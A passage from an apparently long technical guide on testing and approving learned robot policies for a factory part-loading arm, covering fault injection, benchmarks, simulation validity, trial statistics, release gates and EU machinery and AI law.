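| 7 | Glare | Centred | At wear limit | Spare part |
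| 8 | Glare | Shifted 10 mm | New | Tool |
| 9 | Glare | Tilted 5° | Half worn | None |

Test 5 can reveal whether the loader fails when dim light coincides with worn pads. If the loader fails only when the part is also tilted, none of the nine tests can reveal it, because only test 5 combines dim light with worn pads, and its part is shifted instead of tilted. The nine tests include 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. A set of 27 tests could cover them all.

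The case for testing only pairs of conditions comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) summarise studies by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that one or two conditions caused most failures and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all failures involved between one and six. Learned policies may not follow this pattern. They also fail by chance, so a combination that causes failure in 30% of episodes has a 70% chance of passing a single one.

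Free tools can generate such tables for conditions with unequal numbers of levels and leave out impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names ACTS and PICT among them. However, the real aim is to find failures, not to cover every pair. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, judges a reduced test set by how many of the full set's failures it exposes. An evaluator of the loader could run all 81 combinations in simulation and check how many of the failures the nine tests catch.

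Testers should first introduce critical failures one at a time. If a camera freezes just as a dummy crosses the light curtain, the curtain stops the arm and testers can't tell whether the system detected the frozen image.

### Changes during the task: LIBERO-MAX

Most robot benchmarks set the scene before the robot moves and then leave it alone. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, changed it during the task. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 8,000 simulated cases, 1,000 for each of eight events:

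- the target object moves
- the place where it has to go moves
- the camera shifts
- the lighting changes
- noise and a blocked patch appear in the image
- the colours of the scene change
- five irrelevant objects appear
- an obstacle appears near the target.

Each case has two runs. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the simulator restores the same starting state and replays the first run's actions until the gripper first comes close to a chosen object. It then triggers the event, and the policy continues in the changed scene. Since both runs are identical up to that moment, a difference in outcome isn't due to a different start or an earlier mistake.

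All 14 policies did worse with the events, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Five of them show the range.

| Policy | Success without the event | Success with the event | Successes lost to the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | 20.8% |
| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | 21.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 69.3% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | 43.3% |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | 56.1% |

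SmolVLA had the smallest drop in percentage points only because it had few successes to lose. It still lost more than half of the cases it could otherwise solve, so the last column is a better measure of how much a change disrupts a policy.

Moving the target lowered success the most for 11 of the 14 policies, while changing the lighting lowered it by at most 7.6 points. But policies differed widely in ways that don't show up in the averages. Image noise reduced Fast-WAM's success from 43.4% to 0.3%. When the camera shifted, X-VLA lost 55.9 points and HiMem-WAM lost none, so a buyer can't infer one policy's weak points from another's.

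More frequent observations didn't remove the losses. When Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four policies carried out between observations, the event still lowered success by at least 11.1 points at every setting. Software that filled in blocked patches of the images and filtered out noise helped X-VLA somewhat, raising its success after the noise event from 40.7% to 47.7% on 300 cases.

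A further experiment compared a camera that shifted during the task with one that had already shifted at the start. X-VLA succeeded in 12.4% of cases when the camera shifted midway and in 1.3% when it had shifted beforehand, probably because it had already made progress in the normal view. But in 84 cases across three policies, the policy succeeded when the camera had shifted beforehand and failed when it shifted midway, so neither test can replace the other.

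Some cases may have become impossible after the event. Automated checks confirmed that objects were stable, visible and within the workspace, but Zhang and colleagues had not completed their human feasibility audit. Impossible cases could explain some of the loss on moved targets, where every policy lost at least 23.9 points. They matter less for obstacles, where no policy lost more than 8.3 points, and for camera shifts, which left HiMem-WAM's success unchanged. The benchmark also doesn't measure contact or force. All its events come before the grasp, so an evaluator of the loader should add changes during placement, where one policy in RoboRecover recovered least often.

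### Injecting faults

To test a critical failure, the evaluator usually has to cause it. There are three places to do so.

| Where | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A program between the camera and the policy repeats the last image | What the real camera driver does when a cable comes loose |
| Simulation | A joint locks or becomes stiff | Real contact, wear and delays |
| Hardware | Someone unplugs the camera or oils the part so that it slips | Faults that are too dangerous or expensive to cause |

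Software injection is cheap and repeatable, and it records the exact onset of the fault. It also works on real robots. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera of a real arm, π0.5 still completed nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine the arm touched something it shouldn't have. This never happened with the cameras working. Training the policy on black images raised success under some faults but could also increase unintended contact. A supplier's fix for a fault therefore needs the same safety measurements as the original system.

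Simulation is the best place to first test faults that could damage the arm. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint at a time on a simulated seven-joint arm. The success rate for π0.5 fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4%, ranging from 0% with the second joint locked to 86.9% with the sixth locked. Testing only the sixth joint would have made the policy look robust. Extra friction left the tasks physically possible but still reduced average success to between 55% and 61%.

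Adding random errors to the policy's commands is an easier test, but it doesn't imitate a damaged joint. Jo and colleagues found that random errors and joint faults put the arm into clearly different states. When they locked a joint and later released it, the policy was less likely to finish the task the longer the joint had been locked. The evaluator should therefore test temporary faults as well as permanent ones.

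*CAPABLE* (2026) points out that there are too many combinations of joint, fault type and severity to cover in training, and a test set can't cover them all either. The evaluator can use simulation to find the joints where faults do the most harm, then test a few of them on the real arm, for instance by having the motor controller restrict a joint's movement.

Before the first hardware test, the evaluator tests the stop function, clears everyone out of the fenced area and isolates the welding robot. The safety controller stays active, and the injection program must have no access to it. The first runs are slow and use a plastic dummy part, or water instead of reagents in a laboratory. Each injected fault should end automatically after a set time. After the tests, someone inspects the locating pins, removes the injection program and repeats a few normal cases, because a forgotten test fault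 could cause an accident in production.

### Stating the expected response beforehand

For each fault, the evaluator writes down how soon the system must detect it, which safe state it must reach, and what it must report. Without these requirements, any harmless outcome can look like a pass. For example, a test may require a loader to stop when its camera image freezes, because the next part may be in a different place. A loader that keeps going fails this test even if it seats the current part correctly.

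The time limit should be based on the harm it has to prevent. Suppose the image freezes when the arm is 100 mm from the fixture and moving at 0.25 m/s. The loader brakes at 2.5 m/s², so the arm needs 12.5 mm to stop. It covers the other 87.5 mm in 0.35 seconds, so a limit of 0.3 seconds leaves a small margin.

A check that each image has a new frame number could detect a frozen wrist camera within a few frames. Watching the arm's movements would reveal the fault more slowly. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, the commands after a freeze pointed in almost the same direction as normal ones for the first 20 steps, about a second, and bore no relation to them after two and a half seconds.

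The test set also needs a fault that leaves the task looking complete. For the loader, the evaluator can put a 2 mm metal shim on one of the rest pads. The arm makes all the right movements and the part looks seated on camera, but the gap is four times the permitted 0.5 mm. A loader with no sensor at the pads may be unable to detect the gap. In that case, the test shows whether a separate check keeps the clamps open and the welding robot waiting.

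### A test matrix for the loading arm

The matrix below combines these choices, with invented limits. The critical cases must pass in every repetition, and the next section covers how many repetitions are needed.

| Class | Condition | Expected behaviour | Measures | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Three part types in the usual mix, with people walking past outside the zone | Seats the part and reports completion | Success rate, false alarms, unnecessary stops | At least 95% seated within 84 s; alarms in at most 5% of completed episodes |
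| Variation | The nine combinations of light, position, wear and clutter | Seats the part or asks for help | Success rate for each combination, limit breaches | At least 85% seated in each; no force above 80 newtons |
| Variation | Five wordings of the same instruction | Loads the same part each time | Wrong parts, success rate | No wrong part reported as correct; at least 90% seated |
| Variation | Part moves 50 mm in the rack during the reach | Looks again, then picks it up or asks for help | Success rate, contact with the rack | At least 85% seated; no contact above the force limit |
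| Critical | Wrist camera unplugged | Stops and reports a sensor failure | Detection time, final state, report | Detects within 0.3 s; part still held |
| Critical | Image freezes 100 mm from the fixture | Stops before contact and reports failure | Detection time, distance to the fixture | Detects within 0.3 s; no contact |
| Critical | Network messages arrive 0.5 s late | Stops without finishing its stored movements | Distance moved after the delay begins | Stops within 0.3 s; no movement until a person restarts it |
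| Critical | Part slips in the gripper | Raises an alarm, stops and reports failure | Detection delay, report | Alarm within 2.6 s; no claim of success |
| Critical | Dummy enters through the light curtain | Safety controller stops the arm | Stopping time and distance | At rest within the time used to place the curtain |
| Critical | Sensor reads "clamps open" while they are closed | Notices that a second sensor disagrees and stays outside | Entries into the fixture, report | No entry; reports a sensor conflict |
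| Critical | One joint moves less than commanded | Stops and reports an actuator fault | Gap between commanded and actual position | Stops before the gap at the gripper reaches 10 mm |
| Critical | Shim under a part that looks seated | Reports failure or uncertainty; clamps stay open | False success declarations, clamp movements | No claim of success; no clamping |

The last row has two requirements because a separate check may keep the clamps open even when the loader falsely reports success. The check protects the line, but the loader's reports are still unreliable. Recording both results shows which part of the system needs work.

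### What simulation can replace

Simulation can run thousands of cases that would take months on a real arm, but its success rates can be too high or too low. On the low-cost arm in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than in reality. GR00T put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was lighter and moved when the arm touched it. RUIBench's real-robot results were also far below its simulated ones, although its real tests used only five of the tasks. In *DREAM* (2026), however, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success.

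Simulation is usually better at ranking policies. DREAM's simulator ranked its three policies correctly on both tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned video model in place of a physics simulator, and its scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a ranking from real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind, compared a similar video model with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately and predicted which changes to the scene would reduce performance most, but it underestimated success rates.

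The loading arm may be a harder case. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 between simulation and reality. Agreement was worst on tasks that need precise alignment or complex contact, and the arm needs both to seat a metal part on two pins.

A simulator can also get a good ranking score when its success rates are far from the real ones. Many studies score ranking by the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any policy the simulator ranks wrongly against it. It then averages these values over all policies. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the simulator picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, real success was 40% and 35%, while simulated success was 37.5% and 73.75%. The violation for that pair is 0.05 because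 the real difference was 5 points, but the simulator overrated the second policy by almost 39 points.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises validating a simulator with paired simulated and real runs instead of trusting realistic images. Such pairs can also correct the simulated success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs all the cases in simulation and a random sample of them on the real robot as well. In its simplest form, the estimate is

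real success rate ≈ simulated rate over all cases + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired cases

Suppose the loader succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated cases. In 50 of these, chosen at random, it succeeds 47 times in simulation and 41 times in reality. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 92% gives an estimated real success rate of 80%. If the only disagreements were six cases that succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, the estimate is about as precise as one from 70 real trials without simulation. If simulation and reality had disagreed in 20 of the 50 cases, ten in each direction, the estimate would be less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone. In *SO-101 Bench*, paired episodes agreed between 56% and 91% of the time, so evaluators should check agreement before running any large simulated test.

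Simulating critical failures can help find dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. Google DeepMind's team edited hazards into images of a table, ran the policy in the video model, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot. But a fault that is harmless in a learned simulator may still cause harm in reality. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that such models are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, with few examples of failure. Simulation also can't confirm how long the real brakes take or what a real camera driver does after a fault. For the loader, a reasonable plan is to use simulation to compare versions and find weak spots, and real trials to measure the final success rate, the seating tolerance and the response to every critical failure that testers can cause safely.

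### Keeping some cases unseen

Developers who know the test cases can improve the score without improving the system. They may train on the same nine combinations or adjust a threshold until a particular frozen image triggers it. NVIDIA similarly warns that when developers train and test a policy in the same simulator, a high score may show only that the policy has memorised the set-up.

The evaluator should therefore split the cases into a development set, which the supplier can use freely, and a held-out set, which somebody outside the development team keeps secret. The supplier should still know the operating limits and required responses. Only the details of the held-out cases stay hidden, such as exact part positions, the wording and when a fault begins. It's better to hold out whole conditions, such as a new kind of clutter, than a few more positions between those the supplier has already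 seen. A program that generates many different scenes can also help, and *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses one to make overfitting to the test difficult.

Zhang and colleagues chose the LIBERO-MAX cases without looking at any policy's results. An evaluator should do the same, because a test set made up of one supplier's known failures would favour its competitors.

Repeated use makes scores on a held-out set less reliable, even if the cases stay secret. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions that each have a true success rate of 90%, and each runs 100 episodes. The best of them will score about 94% on average through luck alone. The evaluator should limit the number of submissions, record them all, and test the chosen version on fresh cases. Once a supplier has seen the details of a failed case, the evaluator should move it to the development set and replace it with a new one.

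## How many trials are needed and when to approve production use

A loader that seats 63 parts in 70 trials has an observed success rate of 90%. Its true rate, the share it would seat in an endless run under the same conditions, could be several percentage points higher or lower. The evaluator has to allow for this uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit.

### Exact intervals

The Clopper–Pearson method calculates a range for the true success rate directly from the binomial distribution. For 63 successes in 70 trials, the 95% interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 63 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, 63 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. NVIDIA gives the same example and adds that 1,030 trials with a 90% success rate narrow the interval to between 88.0% and 91.8%, which is about a quarter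 as wide for about 15 times as many trials.

Estimating a rate among failures takes far more trials, because only the failed episodes count. In 200 trials at 90% success, 20 episodes fail. If the loader reports success in four of them, the estimated share of failures reported as successes is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. Estimating that share to within about 5 points either way takes roughly 250 failures, or 2,500 trials. For a loader that succeeds 99% of the time, it would take 25,000 trials.

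The same four false declarations are 2% of all 200 episodes, with a much narrower interval of 0.5% to 5.0%. A limit on false declarations per episode is therefore easier to check in ordinary operation than a limit on the claimed-failure share.

### When nothing goes wrong

A test with no bad events still leaves room for a positive rate. If the true rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

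(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and

upper bound ≈ 3/n

An evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without the event to show that it occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 trials. The table gives the exact numbers of trials and how long the loading arm would take to run them at 84 seconds each.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no events | Time | Trials needed with one event |
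|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 41 minutes | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 1.4 hours | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 7 hours | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 70 hours | 4,742 |

The same numbers apply to repetitions of the critical cases in the test matrix. Ten repetitions with a frozen camera image can reveal a gross fault, but ten passes are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. For a fault that could injure someone, 59 repetitions are a more reasonable minimum, and 299 are feasible if software injects the fault.

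### Trials that are not independent

The formulas assume that one trial's outcome says nothing about the next. Parts loaded from the same rack under the same light tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of separate trials. With batches of m trials and a correlation r between outcomes in the same batch, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

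n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Suppose the evaluator runs 3,000 trials in 100 batches of 30, and r is 0.1. These trials provide about as much information as 770 independent trials. If the event being measured never occurs, the upper bound on its rate is therefore about 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Arkhangelskiy handles this problem by resampling whole episodes when calculating intervals, because the items in one episode share a starting scene and treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. For the loader, the evaluator could resample whole rack loads or shifts. Resampling doesn't help when no bad event has occurred, because no resample will contain one either. The only remedy then is to spread the trials over more days, racks, operators and part deliveries.

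### Stopping a test early

An evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good will approve too many bad systems. Suppose the plan is to pass a loader after 3,000 trials with no events, but one occurs, so the evaluator continues to 4,750 trials and passes the loader if there is no second event. Each rule alone would pass a loader with a true event rate of 1 in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. Using the second rule as a fallback for the first raises that chance to 7.6%. Restarting the count after each event is worse, because any loader would eventually pass.

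*AnyRank* (2026), a study of ranking robot policies, describes this inflation of false positives and notes that a valid test must correct for it. One way is to set the rules before the first trial. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials, then uses a decision rule after each pair of trials to determine whether to continue. *Beyond Binary Success* found that sequential methods saved 25% to 35% of the trials in a set of simulated comparisons. Both papers compare two policies, but the idea also works for testing one system against a limit.

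The test matrix requires at least 85% success in each of its nine combinations of light, position, wear and clutter. Nineteen successes in 19 trials would show this, but a loader with a true success rate of 95% would succeed in all 19 only 38% of the time. A fairer test would have at most a 5% chance of failing a 95% loader and at most a 5% chance of passing an 85% loader. If the number of trials is fixed, this test needs 93 per combination and allows up to eight failures.

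A sequential version, based on a method that Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running score. Each success adds 1 point and each failure subtracts 10. The loader passes at +27 and fails at −27. A loader with no failures passes after 27 trials, and one with three failures in the first six trials fails. A loader that succeeds 95% of the time needs a little over 50 trials on average to reach a limit, and one that succeeds 85% of the time needs about 40. A loader with a success rate near 90% can stay between the limits for much longer, so the plan should also set a maximum, such as 150 trials, after which the result is "not shown".

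### Failures produced on purpose

Staging failures is the quickest way to measure how a system responds to them. The purchase specification for the loader allowed it to report at most 5% of its failures as successes. The evaluator needs 59 failures to show that the loader meets this limit, provided it reports none of them as successes. At a 90% success rate, ordinary testing would take about 590 trials to produce that many failures. The evaluator can stage them in a day or two with shims, slippery parts and blocked pins.

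But staged failures don't show how often failures occur in production, because the evaluator decides how many to cause. Even the claimed-failure share depends on the mix. Suppose the loader falsely reports success for 2% of dropped parts and 60% of slightly misplaced ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a claimed-failure share of 31%. If ordinary operation produces seven dropped and three misplaced parts per 100 tasks, the share is

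(7 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.60) / 10 = 19.4%

The evaluator therefore needs ordinary trials to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, and trials with staged failures to estimate the response to each kind. The staged trials can't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to stage.

### Why a weighted total is unsafe

Some buyers combine all the measures into a single score. In the invented example below, two new loaders each run 3,000 episodes and receive 300 stop demands.

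| | Loader E | Loader F |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 94% |
| False success declarations | 45 | 9 |
| Failed stops | 1 | 0 |
| Severe breaches | 0 | 0 |
| Mean production time lost per fault | 1 min | 2 min |
| Operator minutes per robot hour | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the buyer weights the success rate at 50%, the share of episodes without a false declaration at 10%, the share of stops that worked at 10%, and recovery and human help at 15% each. The recovery score starts at 100 and drops 10 points for each minute lost, and the help score drops 5 points for each operator minute. E then scores 95.3 and F scores 91.0.

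The failed stop lowers E's score by only 0.03 points. E would still win, with 92.0 points, if it had failed to stop on 100 of its 300 stop demands. Giving stops more weight would reduce the problem but not solve it, because enough speed or output could still offset failures to stop.

In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, of Panasonic, argues for "non-compensatory gates", thresholds that a system must meet however well it does elsewhere. The gates cover safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site's boundaries. Running costs are not a gate, because high costs reduce a robot's value but usually don't make its use illegitimate. The paper is a perspective without data, but the arithmetic above is enough to justify gates on stopping.

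### The release table

A release table gives each measure its own requirement. The values here are again invented.

| Measure | Requirement | Loader E | Loader F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stops | None in 300 demands | 1: fail | 0: pass |
| Severe breaches | None in 3,000 episodes | 0: pass | 0: pass |
| False success declarations | 95% upper bound at most 1% of episodes | 1.9%: fail | 0.5%: pass |
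| Success rate | 95% lower bound at least 90% | 96.4%: pass | 93.2%: pass |
| Time lost per fault | Mean at most 3 min | 1 min: pass | 2 min: pass |
| Operator time | At most 5 min per robot hour | 2 min: pass | 4 min: pass |

According to the table, F is ready for the next stage of approval and E is not, although E has the higher success rate, recovers faster and needs less help.

The first two rows are hard limits, so a single event blocks approval until someone finds and corrects the cause. Repeating the test isn't enough, because a stop function that fails on average once in 300 demands has a 37% chance of passing a second set of 300. False declarations occur often enough to measure, so their requirement is an upper bound instead of zero. Recovery and operator time are operational targets. If the system misses one, the buyer might still go ahead by hiring another technician, which wouldn't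 fix a failed stop.

The amount of evidence matters as well as the observed rate. If F had run only 300 episodes with one false declaration, its rate would be about the same, 0.33%, but the upper bound would be 1.6%. The entry should then be "not shown", and F would need more trials. E's 45 false declarations are a clear failure because even the 95% lower bound on its rate is above 1%. Ando also recommends listing untested measures, since these gaps limit what a reader can conclude.

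E's supplier could fix the stop fault and add pad sensors that prevent E from declaring "part loaded" when the gap is too large. If E then had no failed stops in 300 new demands and three false declarations in 3,000 new episodes, the upper bound on its false declaration rate would be 0.3%. E would pass every row and become the better choice.

### Who sets the thresholds

Everyone involved should agree on the limits before the test, and nobody who benefits from a pass should set them alone. The people responsible for the risk assessment should set the hard limits, with advice from the workers who will stand near the machine. The quality manager can derive the limit on false success declarations from which defects later stations catch and what a hidden defect costs. The production manager can set the operational targets, since they mostly affect that manager's budget.

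Ando's scheme leaves the thresholds to each field of use. This makes sense because a 1% false-declaration rate may be tolerable when an automatic inspection station checks the work afterwards, and far too high for a robot that prepares drug doses. However, outsiders learn little from hearing that a system "passed the release table" unless they can see the table, so a supplier who quotes the result should publish the limits and the number of trials.

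### Events too rare to test

Testing alone cannot feasibly show that the most serious events are rare enough. By the 3/n rule, confirming Doosan's published rate of dangerous failures for its protective stop would take about 7.7 million hours without a failure, or 29 years for 30 robots running day and night. The 300 clean stops in the release table only rule out a failure rate above 1%.

Independent safeguards reduce the testing needed. Suppose tests show that the policy moves too fast in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches by a person, and that the safety controller fails to slow it in at most 1 in 100 of those cases. If the two failures are independent, both occur in at most 1 in 100,000 approaches. Showing this directly would take 300,000 approaches without a joint failure, whereas testing separately takes 3,000 failure-free trials for the policy and 300 for the controller. Each separate bound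 has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

The calculation relies heavily on the two protections failing independently. If a dip in the shared power supply disables both in 1 in 10,000 approaches, the joint failure rate is at least ten times the calculated one. The safeguard tests also have to reproduce the situations in which the policy fails, because a controller that always slows a lightly loaded arm at medium speed may not slow a fast-moving arm carrying a heavy part.

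A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, sets out such assumptions so that someone else can challenge them. It starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For the loader, the claim might be that the arm can't strike a person who reaches through the light curtain. It would rest on four others:

- the curtain detects a hand anywhere in the opening, as tests with a rod show
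- the safety controller limits the arm to 1 m/s, whatever the policy commands
- the arm stops within 0.5 seconds at that speed with the heaviest part
- the curtain stands at least as far away as the standard's formula requires.

None of these claims is about how the policy will behave in an unfamiliar scene, which testing can't settle. This is the best reply to the objection, but it works only where a simple device can detect the danger and a safe state exists. It is weaker for a walking robot that may fall when it stops, or for a robot agent that chooses a harmful but permitted chemical mixture. In such cases the buyer may have to restrict the task until a suitable safeguard is available. A hazard can also be missing from an argument, so near misses in production should lead to a review of the argument.

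### Approval in stages

Approval can be given in stages. Each stage below exposes people and products to slightly more risk than the one before. The numbers are examples.

| Stage | What happens | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | The system processes recordings from the cell, and nothing moves | 10,000 recorded cycles produce no forbidden command and few false alarms |
| Running without control | The system receives live images and computes commands, while a person or the old machine loads the parts | Ten shifts pass without a crash, a late message or a forbidden command |
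| Supervised operation | The system controls the arm, and a trained person watches every cycle | It meets the release table |
| Limited production | One cell works one shift a day, and staff inspect every part | 20,000 parts meet the same limits |
| Wider use | More cells and shifts start, and staff inspect one part in ten | No further stage |

Offline replay is inexpensive, but the recorded scene doesn't respond to the system's commands. If the policy would have moved the arm left where the recorded arm moved right, the next image still shows the result of moving right. Replay is therefore better for testing failure detectors and software updates than for estimating success rates.

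Running without control, which engineers often call shadow mode, has the same limitation. It adds real network delays, new parts and changing daylight to the test. The system can also report whether the person's placement is complete, and the evaluator can check those reports against the pad sensors. People misplace parts differently from a policy, so accurate reports at this stage don't replace testing for false declarations while the system is in control.

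Ando proposes similar phases and adds one for transfer to a second site, because a robot may depend on adjustments its engineers made at the first site. A factory that has approved one cell should therefore start the next in supervised operation, with fewer trials if the cells are nearly identical.

The criteria for moving back should be just as definite:

- after a failed stop or a severe breach, switch the arm off, and restart under supervision only after a repair and new tests
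- after an excess of false declarations, return to inspecting every part
- after a change of model version, return to offline replay
- after missing an operational target for two weeks, keep the present number of cells until the cause is clear.

Staff need a number to define "an excess". If F loads 1,000 parts a day and makes false declarations on 0.3% of them, staff should expect about three a day. Eight or more would occur by chance on about 1% of days, so eight is a reasonable trigger while staff inspect every part. Once they inspect only one part in ten, they will see about one false declaration every three days. If the rate then rises to 3%, they will see about three a day, and will see none on only 5% of days. A rise to 1% would take longer to notice.

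Advancing the system to the next stage should require a signature from someone who has read the results, but anyone on the floor should be able to move it back a stage.

### Which changes require new tests

Changing part of the system can invalidate results that depended on it. Ando notes that a new prompt, object label, tool library or model can affect the timing of actions, false stops and operator workload as well as task success. The evaluator can list such changes in advance.

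| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or further training | Whole test set, false declarations, operating limits, detector thresholds; stopping times if the policy can change the arm's speed or posture |
| New prompt, instruction wording or tool list | Normal cases, wording variations, false declarations, hazardous instructions, attempted breaches |
| New failure detector or outcome check | Error rates on stored recordings, then on new episodes |
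| Moved or replaced camera | Normal cases, variations, camera faults, detector thresholds |
| New gripper, heavier part or new brakes | Force limits, stopping time and distance, holding after a power cut, recovery |
| New safety program or settings | Every stop source, restart tests, safeguard distances |
| New site or changed layout | Hazard analysis, safeguard distances, start conditions, normal cases, then a supervised stage |

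A few runs are enough to reveal a large drop in success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues needed only eight to notice that their shirt-folding policy had stopped working after the laboratory was reorganised. At its earlier success rate of 65%, the chance of eight independent runs all failing was about 1 in 4,400. A factory could run eight fixed cases each Monday to catch such drops, including those caused by a provider changing a hosted model without notice.

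Small drops in performance take more trials to detect. Arkhangelskiy cites a need for 600 to 1,500 paired trials per condition to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two policies. A supplier who reports "no significant change" after 50 trials of an update has shown only that the update did not cause a large drop.

### European law and voluntary standards

The Machinery Regulation is the European Union's main law for AI in machinery. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Several of the regulation's requirements correspond to tests in the release table. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, and that no part it holds fall or fly off. A machine must also be able to identify the software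 it needs to operate safely, and keep records of changes to that software.

The regulation also requires that control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems of this kind must allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and each record must be kept for a year. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out. A policy that keeps learning in the factory seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a policy that learned from data and then stays fixed also does, so its manufacturer should settle the question before choosing an assessment procedure.

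That choice matters because an outside body must assess some products. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of these products, including safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. A camera model that stops the arm when it detects a person could fall into that category, but a policy that only loads parts and runs behind a conventional safety controller is less likely to.

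The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion may cover a one-off microscope set-up, but probably not a pipetting robot on general sale. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as its manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

A later change can have the same effect. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes one counts as the manufacturer and has to repeat the CE marking procedure, according to Cyprus's labour inspectorate in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. A new prompt will rarely meet this definition, but a policy update might if it makes the arm reach further and requires a new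 scanner linked to the safety controller. The definition covers far fewer changes than the list of technical retests above, so an update can need new trials without a new CE marking.

A regulation amending the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

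| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The amendment also states that AI used only for purposes such as quality control or automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that checks the appearance of welds would probably fall outside the definition, but one that detects people would not. Connected machines are subject to separate cybersecurity requirements under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting obligations have applied since 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*.

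Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves AI safety functions in machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties, such as those on data governance, until 2028. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both are correct. A manufacturer whose person-detecting camera fails is still responsible for an unsafe machine, but for now the Machinery Regulation has no detailed rules on selecting and documenting the camera's training data.

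Unlike these laws, standards such as ISO 10218 and ISO 13855 are voluntary, although a contract can require them. If the EU has formally referenced a standard under the regulation, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until AI standards for machinery are available, high-risk AI systems in machinery can gain that presumption through standards referenced under the AI Act. Before the final text appeared, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that manufacturers without harmonised standards still have to carry out a risk assessment based on current technical standards. A buyer outside the EU needs to check local machine-safety and workplace law, since a CE marking doesn't establish compliance with it.
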